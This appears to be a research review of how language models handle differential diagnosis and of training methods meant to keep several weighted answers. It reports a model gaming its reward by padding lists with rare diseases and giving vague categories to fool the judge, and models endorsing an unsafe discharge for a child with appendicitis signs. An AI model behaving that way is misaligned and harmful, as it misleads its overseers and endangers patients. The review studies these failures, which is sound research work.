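*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the models answered questions first about the differential, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Failure rates were highest for the differential, often above 0.80, and lowest for the final diagnosis.

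These were select-all questions, in which several options can be right. An answer passed only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. If the correct options for the invented patient were pneumonia, tuberculosis and embolism, an answer that listed all three plus bronchitis would fail, and so would one that listed only pneumonia.

Under this rule, even a fairly accurate model fails most of the time. Suppose a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only 20% of the time, a failure rate of 0.80. The 21 models' overall accuracy, which covers every stage and seems to include partial credit, was between 0.81 and 0.90. By that measure, the models scored about 8 points lower on differentials than on questions about tests and 21 points lower than on final diagnoses, which is a real weakness but a much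 smaller one than the failure rates suggest.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models collapse prematurely onto single answers, whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty. The failure rate can't establish this, because it doesn't distinguish answers that left out a plausible condition from answers that listed one too many. No clinicians took the test either, so we don't know how often they would fail under the same rule. The researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham, put the result more strongly than the paper did. It said in a press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that all the models failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

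The team also left optional reasoning settings off, which it describes as testing "the base models only". Here "base models" means finished assistants without extra reasoning, not models that have only been pretrained. Models that their developers had optimized for reasoning still scored higher overall, so the assistants might have produced better lists with the settings on.

### Better results from whole answers

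The favorable result comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied advice that GPT-4o gave through the clinics' record system in 2024. After writing their notes, clinicians could press a button that prompted the model for feedback on the differential, among other things. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and judged that 83% of the responses considered alternatives well or rightly endorsed the clinician's own list. Another 15% did so only partly. In one of those, a five-year-old had had a runny nose and snoring for a month, and the model focused on sinusitis without considering enlarged adenoids.

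Some of the 83% reflects agreement with a list that a clinician had already written, which is easier than writing one. But the model also seems to have caught omissions. The reviewers found that the clinicians' first notes left out a critical diagnosis in 230 cases (16%), while the model's advice did so in 37 (2.5%). The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it could build on the clinicians' notes and the reviewers counted its omissions only where they considered the advice potentially harmful. Still, the study is good evidence that a post-trained model can consider alternatives when asked.

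*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 did better than physicians on several sets of written cases, including published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) adds that the model also did better on real emergency department cases. The article suggests that such models may be especially useful for second opinions early in care, when information is limited, although Rao and colleagues found models weakest at that stage.

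Ratings of whole differentials depend heavily on the rater. When two physicians scored lists for emergency cases in the *Science* study, they gave exactly the same score 54% of the time. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second human panel rescored 30 cases. Its scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the first panel's for the diagnosis itself but only 0.11 for the differential, so the two panels hardly agreed on which lists were good. A jury of language models agreed better with the first panel, with a correlation of 0.52. The Kenyan figure of 83% might therefore be quite different with other reviewers.

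Checking whether a list contains a known diagnosis avoids this problem, and by that test older models did poorly on rare diseases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the recorded features of 5,213 patients with genetic diseases. The best model, o1-preview, listed the right disease among its top ten for 36.8% of patients. Exomiser, a conventional program that compares a patient's features with profiles of known diseases, did so for 58.5%. When a model lists several diseases but misses the right one, the cause may be a lack of knowledge about rare diseases, which is a different problem from settling on one answer too soon.

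### Noticing that information is missing

Even a good list of diagnoses can be the wrong response if the patient has left out something important. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines premature closure in a model as committing to an answer when it would be safer to ask a question, abstain, send the patient for care or refuse. Clinicians usually use the term more narrowly.

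The team tested five models in three ways. They took multiple-choice questions from an American and an African medical exam collection and removed the correct option from half the questions. The models could abstain, but they still picked one of the remaining options about 70% of the time. The team also used 861 open-ended health questions and 191 adversarial requests that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. They ran each test once with an ordinary prompt and once with a safety prompt, and the table gives the rate of premature closure with each prompt.

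| Model | American exam questions with no right option | Open-ended health questions | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

For exam questions, the safety prompt instructed models to abstain unless they were highly confident. Every model improved with this prompt. Grok 3 improved most, but it also became less accurate on questions that had a right answer, while the other four models lost only about one point of accuracy on average. An incomplete list of options also misled the students tested by Kämmer and colleagues.

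The models' failure to notice missing information is clearer on the open-ended questions. When a question lacked important details but contained no sign of danger, the rate of premature closure ranged from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. When details were missing but the problem might have been urgent, the rate was 5% to 36%. The models mostly recognized possible emergencies but rarely asked for more information about complaints that seemed harmless.

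Those two rates measure different faults, though. For urgent questions, premature closure meant giving advice without sending the patient for appropriate care. For low-risk questions, it meant answering without asking for clarification, so a response that listed six possible causes could still count.

One patient described recurrent hand tremors but said little about when they happened or what might have triggered them. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. This response scored 0.08 on criteria written by physicians, where 1 is full marks. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 mentioned possible causes briefly, prioritized a medical evaluation and explained when to seek emergency care, and its score rose to 0.75.

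This answer listed plenty of alternatives and still did badly, because the patient needed further evaluation more than a long list. A good answer would give the possibilities that fit the known facts and also identify the missing information that would narrow them down. It might name a few common causes, ask what medicines the patient takes and say who should examine the tremor. The safety prompt for open-ended questions told models to express uncertainty "rather than speculating". This may make answers more cautious but reduce the number of alternatives they name, and the list did get shorter in this case.

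In one adversarial request, a five-year-old had several classic signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for discharge notes with oral antibiotics and a check-up the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge with both prompts, sometimes even while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

Language models also judged the open-ended tests. GPT-5.4, one of the five models tested, gave the main ratings, although a second judge (Claude Opus 4.7, also one of the five) mostly agreed with it.

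### Asking for the missing findings

In some evaluations, the model must collect the evidence itself. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) gave six models a brief description of a patient. The models then had to question the patient, request examinations and order tests before naming their diagnoses. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, putting the right diagnosis first in 35% of cases and in its top five in 48%. When it received the full record at the start, those figures were 69% and 86%.

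All six models were less likely to include the right diagnosis in five guesses after their own questioning than in a single guess with the full record. A longer list didn't make up for the findings they had failed to obtain. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported an average confidence of 77% in its final diagnoses, which looks far too high beside an accuracy of 35% or 48%. The comparison is rough, because a near miss with the wrong diagnostic code counted as an error.

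Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in July with 32 models and 20 difficult blood cancer cases, reported in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to planning long-term treatment, and the models had to request information one item at a time. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where genetic results often determined the exact diagnosis and treatment.

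Models that obtained more of the information were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. A better model may both ask more questions and interpret the answers better, so this doesn't prove that asking more would have helped the others. All 32 models scored lowest on differential reasoning, averaging 43.6%, compared with 58.8% for treatment and 66.6% for diagnosis.

The researchers separately graded the written reasoning of the 17 models that showed it in full, and it earned 89% of the available points for differential diagnosis. The two scores come from different scales, so they can't be compared directly. But they raise the possibility that the models' reasoning includes alternatives that their answers omit. If so, a patient who sees only the answer would miss those alternatives, and the remedy would be to change how the model writes its conclusions.

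When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its last-round diagnosis was still not fully right in 66% of cases. This is partly because the last round required a more specific diagnosis, and many diagnoses that started out correct also lost credit for lacking the exact subtype. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. The paper names stopping the search too soon, premature closure and anchoring (sticking with a first impression) as the main reasoning errors, but its annotators found errors in only 8.8% of the reasoning they examined.

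### Patients with more than one condition

CLIMB, a benchmark from September 2026, tests the newest models in any of these studies, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash. Kesmen and colleagues created simulated patients with one to four conditions each. A model could ask a patient up to 20 questions and then had to choose the patient's conditions from a list. None of the six models identified the exact set in more than 10% of these conversations. Even when the models received the complete record instead of asking questions, the best one identified the exact set in only 26% of cases.

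An answer with even one extra condition fails in CLIMB, as it does in the test by Rao and colleagues. When a patient had only one condition, the models often found it but added wrong ones. CLIMB's correct answers include only the conditions the patient has, so a reasonable differential, which lists conditions the patient might have, can score zero.

In one experiment on how GPT-5.6 missed a second condition, each patient had two equally severe conditions, and the opening complaint came from one of them. GPT-5.6 found that condition about twice as often as the other, although its instructions said not to stop at one diagnosis. When the opening complaint included symptoms that both conditions could cause, it found the other condition 51% of the time, up from 37%.

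When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions, it mostly added wrong diagnoses. It ended with an average of only 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for patients with four, so stopping too early can't be the main reason it missed conditions. The evidence wasn't too weak either, because a simple statistical model recovered at least 79% of the exact sets of conditions from the complete records in one of the two groups of cases.

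Kesmen and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if diagnoses exclude one another, so that evidence for one counts against the rest. If a patient had both pneumonia and a clot, a model could then drop the clot as soon as pneumonia looked certain. However, the patients were artificial, and nobody has shown how often this happens in real consultations.

### Changing the list when new evidence arrives

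A differential also has to change by the right amount when a result comes in. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a type of exam that medical educators use to assess this. Examinees read a case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then judge how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. Their scores depend on how closely their answers agree with those of a panel of experts.

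The usual scale runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The invented patient's negative blood test lowered the probability of embolism from 20% to 4%, so −2 would be a good answer. The probability of tuberculosis rose only from 30% to 36%, so 0 or perhaps +1 would be appropriate. A model that answered +2 for tuberculosis would have the direction right but exaggerate the change.

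McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 750 questions of this kind. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while o1-preview scored 58.2%. The better models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and fully qualified specialists. Models trained for reasoning overused the ends of the scale and had trouble recognizing when a finding should change nothing. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, models treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90% of the time.

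Experts don't fully agree on these questions either. Mehandru and colleagues built a harder version from real emergency cases, in which each new finding can change the likelihood of three to five competing diagnoses. Two emergency physicians working independently gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. A model that differs from a panel by one point on the scale may therefore be within the normal range of expert opinion, but an answer of +2 is harder to defend when nearly everyone says 0.

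A model's own earlier estimate can also affect its next one. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models to estimate from intensive care records how likely a patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. When their main model could see its previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. However, the model was small, and its estimates were barely better than chance even when it couldn't see the previous one.

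In another experiment, the researchers kept the current findings the same and changed the previous estimate from 10% to 90%, which raised the new estimate by 26 points. Some effect is reasonable, because the earlier assessment may reflect information missing from the current findings. The main model's uneven response to evidence is a clearer fault: strong evidence of worsening raised its estimate by 45 points, while matching evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how far each estimate could move before reaching 0% or 100%.

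If a model handled embolism this way, it might respond properly to a positive blood test but leave the probability too high after a negative one, and the patient would stay on an anticoagulant unnecessarily. The study covered only open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence of how leading commercial models would behave.

### Whether preference tuning is responsible

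No study found so far compares the base and preference-tuned versions of one model on differential diagnoses. Nearly all the results above describe finished assistants, so they can't show which stage of training is responsible.

The script concordance results come closest to identifying the training stage responsible, but reports of them disagree. University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) states that some changes meant to improve models' reasoning had made them more overconfident. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025) instead attributes the problem to tuning meant to make models "more helpful", which sounds more like preference tuning. The university's account fits the reported answer patterns better, since it was the reasoning models that overused the ends of the scale. But o3, a reasoning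 model, scored highest, and the models differ in many other ways.

Pretraining could also be part of the cause. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models ask for too little information because they learned mostly from finished cases, in which nobody has to decide what to find out next. A base model would have learned from the same cases. Preference tuning might then make the habit worse if judges prefer immediate answers over questions, or reduce it if they reward questions. None of these experiments tested whether it does either.

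Most of the tests also asked for a differential, a set of diagnoses or a choice among options, so they measure what a model can do on request. A model could do well on them and still mention only pneumonia to a patient who asks "what's wrong with me?" The hand-tremor case is weak evidence against this concern, because Grok 3 gave a detailed differential when the patient had only described the symptoms. However, it is a single response, and the prompt had told the model to answer as an experienced physician.

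Researchers who compare the published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after preference tuning should therefore run each case twice, once asking for a differential and once giving only the patient's description. They should count plausible conditions that the answers omit separately from implausible ones that they add. If tuberculosis disappeared only from the answers to the plain description, tuning would have changed what the model includes without being asked for a list, and a standing instruction to list alternatives might be enough to fix it. If tuberculosis also disappeared from the requested lists, the developers would probably have to change the training.

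## Training models to give several weighted answers

If a model leaves out tuberculosis even when someone asks for a list, its developers have to change what training rewards. Some researchers have kept the reward for matching an answer key but added a reward for stating confidence accurately or for giving additional answers. Others have changed preference tuning so that it narrows a model's responses less. These methods address different problems, and models trained with most of them would still tell the invented patient about only one disease.

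### Rewarding honest confidence

Under ordinary RLVR, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model gives one answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted part is the Brier penalty for a single answer.

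Suppose the model tells the invented patient "pneumonia", which has a 50% chance of being right. If it states full confidence, it scores 1 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of zero. If it states 50% confidence, it scores 0.75 or −0.25, for an average of 0.25. In general, an answer with probability $p$, stated with confidence $p$, scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. That gives 0.25 for pneumonia, 0.09 for tuberculosis and 0.04 for embolism, so the model scores highest by naming the most likely disease and stating its probability accurately.

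Some other penalties for wrong confidence would encourage absurd answers. A model can avoid the penalty by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. Any honest attempt earns more than that under RLCR, but under a logarithmic penalty, "pneumonia" at 50% confidence would average about −0.19, so the absurd answer would score higher. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier penalty and similar penalties with an upper limit avoid this problem.

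A 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model was trained on 20,000 trivia questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both of those paragraphs were removed from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
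| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| After RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| After RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR made calibration on HotpotQA nearly perfect with almost no loss of accuracy. RLVR also reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, although it is often blamed for overconfidence, perhaps because the model's accuracy rose towards the confidence it was already stating. It worsened calibration only on the other test sets. RLCR's error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, so a model trained this way could be badly calibrated on questions about patients even if it is well calibrated on trivia.

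The reward mattered much more than the prompt. When Damani and colleagues told the RLVR model to analyze its own uncertainty before stating a confidence, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR does not restore tuberculosis as an answer, though. Its best response to the invented patient is "pneumonia, 50%" every time, so the patient learns that another diagnosis is equally likely but not which one.

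### Rewarding a list

In March 2026, Puri and colleagues extended the idea to lists. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, works like this:

1. The prompt asks for exactly $K$ different answers in one response, each with a confidence.
2. The model reasons about the candidates together and then writes the list.
3. A program compares each answer with the reference answers and gives one point for each match.
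4. For each answer, the program squares the gap between the stated confidence and 1 (if the answer matched) or 0 (if it didn't). It subtracts the average of these squares from the points.
5. If two answers are the same, the response loses its whole reward. On questions with only one right answer, it also loses a separate reward for correct formatting if the confidences add up to more than 100%.

Leaving out the formatting reward, this comes to

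$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - c_i)^2$$

A version without confidences keeps only the first sum.

For the invented patient, a list of all three diseases with honest weights earns an average reward of 0.793. If $K$ is two, the highest-scoring list is pneumonia and tuberculosis. It leaves out embolism because the reward favors the most probable conditions and has no term for how dangerous they are.

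The list also has to have a fixed length. The penalty is averaged over the answers, so adding "scurvy, 0%" as a fourth answer would lower the penalty and raise the reward from 0.793 to 0.845. A model that could choose the length of its list would learn to pad it with answers like this.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 simulated patients from DDXPlus, with $K$ set to three. The target for each patient is a set of plausible conditions. The table shows their coverage score and how often the first answer was right.

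| Training and prompt | Coverage score | First answer right |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, asked for a list | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Single-answer RLVR, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Single-answer RLVR, asked for a list | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Multi-Answer RL without confidences | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Multi-Answer RL with confidences | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Models trained to give lists scored 0.79, compared with 0.67 for single-answer models asked for a list. But training on single answers had already produced the larger gain, raising the score for requested lists from 0.31 to 0.67. So in this experiment, rewarding one answer at a time did not destroy the model's ability to list alternatives. Some of the improvement may come from learning DDXPlus's names for diseases, because the scoring required an exact match.

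First-answer accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The list format seems to be responsible, since asking the single-answer model for a list caused the same drop. The reward also doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put the best one first. On short Python programs, however, first-answer accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

The ranking of the methods by coverage is probably sound, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper defines coverage as the share of the model's answers that are right, not the share of the reference list that the model recovers. The reported scores don't fit that definition. If 79% of all answers were right but only 42% of first answers were, about 98% of second and third answers would have to be right, which is implausible. An appendix also gives a coverage of 0.68, rather than 0.79, for the same list length.

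For each patient, thirty separate responses from the single-answer model contained about four different diagnoses, while ten three-answer lists from the model trained with Multi-Answer RL contained about eight. Multi-Answer RL therefore increased variety across samples as well as within each response. A three-answer list also used 57% as many tokens as three separate responses, which tended to repeat much of the same reasoning.

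### How good the weights were

On DDXPlus, adding the confidence penalty reduced the calibration error for the first answer from 0.16 to 0.01, compared with 0.34 for single-answer RLVR. Puri and colleagues also compared the stated chance that at least one answer was right with how often that happened, and this error fell from 0.13 to 0.02. However, the Brier penalty across all three answers barely improved, from 0.19 to 0.18. The confidences matched actual accuracy more closely on average but were not much better at separating right conditions from wrong ones.

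One of their sample cases closely resembles the invented patient, with fever, chest pain and a bloody cough. The model gave embolism 45%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 20%. The reference list had nine conditions, including acid reflux and stable angina, but not embolism. The reward therefore counted embolism as a mistake, and more training on such cases could teach the model to replace it with bronchitis, which was on the list. A method that rewards agreement with a reference differential is limited by the quality of that differential.

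Calibration was much worse on HotpotQA, where each question has one right answer and the model often lacks the evidence to find it. The model's three answers included the right one only 27% of the time, so well-calibrated confidences would have added up to about 27% on average, but the model tended to make them add up to 100%. Its calibration error for first answers was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained with RLCR to give a single answer.

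The reward didn't require the probabilities to total 100%. Puri and colleagues attribute the model's habit of making them do so to a strong prior tendency that training failed to overcome. In diagnosis, this habit would be harmful whenever the true disease is missing from the list, because its probability would be assigned to the listed diseases. Adding "none of these" to the list might help, but the experiments didn't include that option.

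These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the medical cases were simulated. They show that developers can train a model to give useful lists, but because the comparison is with RLVR rather than preference tuning, they don't show that preference tuning had removed such lists.

### Separating the two halves of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues, who showed how preference tuning turns a narrow majority into near-certainty, propose changing the penalty instead of the reward. The KL penalty combines two quantities. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is low when the model gives responses that were likely under the reference model. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. Ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight, $\beta$. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, $\alpha$:

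$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. A larger $\alpha$ flattens the distribution without tying the model more closely to the reference model. A DPO-style version needs only the usual preference pairs.

Suppose doctors split 50/30/20 on the best diagnosis for the invented patient, the reference model starts with the same split, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

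| $\alpha$ | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | Embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 99.6% | 0.4% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 19% |

At $\alpha = 1$ the shares nearly match the doctors' opinions. In practice, quality fell at high values of $\alpha$, and the method worked best between ordinary RLHF and proportional shares. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the preference data may be one reason, since amplifying the majority also cancels raters' mistakes.

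The formula is equivalent to applying a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ to whole responses. For a one-token diagnosis, this is the same as raising the ordinary sampling temperature. The advantage appears only in longer text, where raising the ordinary temperature soon produces nonsense, while the new objective keeps the best complete responses the most likely.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, using nine pairs of quality and diversity measures. On all nine, it gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at raised temperatures. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts per problem, it outperformed plain DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where varied attempts are less useful.

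It also made the probabilities of multiple-choice letters better calibrated than before preference tuning, with similar accuracy. This repairs one harm from DPO, but the reader never sees those probabilities. A patient who asks once still gets one diagnosis, and a higher $\alpha$ only makes that diagnosis more likely to be embolism.

### Choosing unusual responses to reward

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO formula but changes how the pairs of responses are chosen. Developers who build pairs with a reward model usually use the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, sampled many responses to each prompt and separated out a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. They then used the most unusual high-scoring response as the preferred one and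 the most typical low-scoring response as the rejected one. They tried several ways to measure how unusual a response is, including its probability under the model and how rare its words are.

In the first test of DivPO, models invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The number of different names, cities and jobs, as a share of valid outputs, averaged 24% for the original Llama chat model, 8.5% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, with both methods using freshly sampled responses. In a second test, models listed keywords for a story with a given title. At one setting, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower.

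Those tasks suit the method because one invented name is as good as another. In diagnosis, if the threshold is loose enough for the high-scoring group to include all three of the invented patient's diseases, the preferred response will be "embolism", because it is the rarest. Lanchantin and colleagues aim to make all high-scoring responses similarly probable, so the model could end up naming embolism as often as pneumonia. A stricter threshold avoids this but leaves only pneumonia in the group, so the alternatives are lost again.

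### One model with several numbered roles

More variety is unwelcome when a question has one known answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that lets the user turn the variety on and off. During training, the prompt assigns the model one of six roles with a bare instruction such as "You are role 3". The model answers each question once in each role, and training compares the six responses.

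Every response earns a quality reward based on a reward model's score. If its quality passes a threshold, it also earns a diversity reward equal to half its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five responses. The threshold depends on how well the original model did on the same question. Penalties discourage tricks such as switching languages or writing at great length. Nobody tells the model what the roles mean, so any differences between them emerge in training.

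When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning first, training raised its average embedding distance on new open-ended requests from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model gave 40 different shades, more than twice as many as the original. When the prompt left out the role, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, though nearly all of the gain came from three tests. When the researchers removed the quality threshold and rewarded only diversity, the answers became very varied but performance collapsed.

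The variety was not always useful. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six printed samples. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" in the title, and at least one, a recent crime novel by Michael Connelly, is a doubtful choice for such lists. When the task was to generate new scientific papers based on earlier work, the method barely increased diversity, and quality fell slightly.

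For the invented patient, each role would still give a separate answer. A developer could run all six and merge the answers into a list, but the list would have no meaningful weights, because training rewards each role for differing from the others, not for matching the probability of a disease. A patient who used the assistant without a role would get its standard response.

### Learning which test to request

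Good advice also needs to include what to find out next. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists possible diseases and requests tests. After receiving the results, it gives a final diagnosis. When the original case report didn't contain a result, another language model simulated one, using a database of how often each disease produces each result.

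The diagnostic reward depends on where the true disease appears on the list. If it is in position $i$ on a list of $n$ diseases, the reward is

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and it is zero if the disease is missing. With $\tau = 0.8$, the setting for the initial list, the three positions on a three-disease list are worth about 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06. For the later diagnosis, a $\tau$ of 1.5 puts more pressure on the model to shorten its list. A bonus of 0.1 goes to test requests that a larger language model judges able to distinguish the listed diseases.

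The diagnostic reward by itself favors a single answer, just as ordinary RLVR does. The values of the positions always add up to one, so the average reward for a list is a weighted average of the diseases' probabilities, which can never exceed the highest of them. For the invented patient, the average reward is 0.44 for the ranked list of three and 0.50 for "pneumonia" alone. The bonus for a useful test could raise the list's total reward above that of the single answer.

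The model's initial lists averaged 7.4 diseases, so it didn't collapse to one diagnosis. The lists included the right disease in 64.8% of 386 test cases, compared with 49.3% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model was less good at choosing among the candidates. After the test results, it put the right disease first in 38.2% of cases, compared with 48.2% for QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. This resembles the trial in which medical students who reflected listed the right diagnosis more often but were no better at picking it. Hua and colleagues don't report how the 7-billion-parameter model did before training, so it is unclear how much their method added.

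They also had to stop the model from exploiting the reward. It learned to add rare diseases to every list in case one matched, and to give categories so broad that the judge would accept them. They therefore penalized diagnoses that contradicted basic facts about the patient, and any diagnosis vague enough to match several diseases that the original doctors had considered and rejected.

Reinforcement learning may not be the best way to teach a model to ask questions. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a smaller Qwen model had to question simulated patients and order tests. Supervised fine-tuning on successful consultations raised the share of essential questions the model asked from 40% to 78%, and its diagnostic accuracy from 26% to 39%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to between 42% and 44%, though this gain is uncertain because there were only 50 test cases, and it did little to improve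 the questioning.

### Advice that changes with the situation

Personal advice raises a related problem, because a good adviser comforts some people and challenges others. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, tested whether models make that distinction. They sorted replies into five "personas", meaning the approach of a single reply:

- **Healer:** supports the person and helps them make their own decision.
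- **Stoic:** challenges the person constructively.
- **Technician:** gives neutral, practical help.
- **Enabler:** comforts the person but accepts unsupported claims or discourages independent judgment.
- **Doomer:** criticizes harshly and offers no way forward.

The team compared popular human replies to 1,280 situations on Reddit with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A language model classified 46% of the human replies as Healer, compared with 91% to nearly 100% of the replies from each of the three models. The effective number of personas was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

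Saved versions of Olmo 3 show that most of the increase in reassurance came at SFT, as in the earlier studies of the model. On a larger set of situations, the Healer share was 27% in the base model, 70% after SFT, 78% after DPO and 74% in the final version. All three judges the team used found a rise in Healer replies, but only one found a fall in overall diversity.

To recover alternative answers, Kumar and colleagues trained models on the human replies in three ways, using the reply alone, the reply preceded by a short plan, or the reply preceded by reconstructed reasoning. Each method raised the effective number of personas from 2.33 to above 4, about the human level. But the models often copied the manner of a challenge without its purpose. When the human reply was Stoic, 57% to 68% of these models' replies took the Doomer persona instead.

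In a blinded study, 178 people who said they had experience giving advice each compared six replies to each of four situations. They ranked the imitation models' replies above the original model's only 23% to 25% of the time when judging what the advice seeker would want now, and 25% to 26% of the time when judging what would help in the longer term. They also rated the imitation replies more than a point worse on seven-point scales for both truthfulness and potential harm. The repair would have seemed successful if the researchers had measured only diversity.

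The team then compared 13 training recipes. The one that gave the best combination of suitable approach and judged quality had two stages:

1. The original model wrote six replies to each situation, three of them with guidance drawn from the human reply. The team picked the reply whose approach was closest to the human one and used SFT to train the model on it. The model learned when to challenge someone, but in its own words.
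2. The model then wrote eight new replies to each situation, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that a language-model judge rated highest on tone, understanding, truthfulness, harmlessness and brevity. The judge did not see the human reply.

When a judge thought a challenge was warranted, the model gave a constructive one 40% of the time after the first stage and 51% after the second. Unwarranted challenges rose from 4.5% to 6.4%, still about half the rate of the imitation models. The model's approach matched the constructive version of the human approach in only 41% of cases.

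A second blinded study, with 159 new participants, compared this model with the original and two others. Participants ranked it above the original 49.5% of the time for what the advice seeker would want now and 56.3% of the time for longer-term help. The advantage in longer-term help is modest, but that measure matters more for advice. The result also suggests that if raters only say which reply they would like to receive, training may miss the benefit of replies that challenge the advice seeker.

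The participants also rated the new model's replies slightly more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the language-model judges had rated them less harmful. Neither study followed anyone who received the advice. The human replies were popular but not necessarily wise, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people may upvote a reply because it is cruel.

The original model may already have had some of the information it needed. The team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations from just before it replied. The classifier identified 75% of the situations that called for a constructive challenge, but the model gave one in only 5% of them. This doesn't prove that the model could use the information, since a classifier given only the input words also did fairly well.

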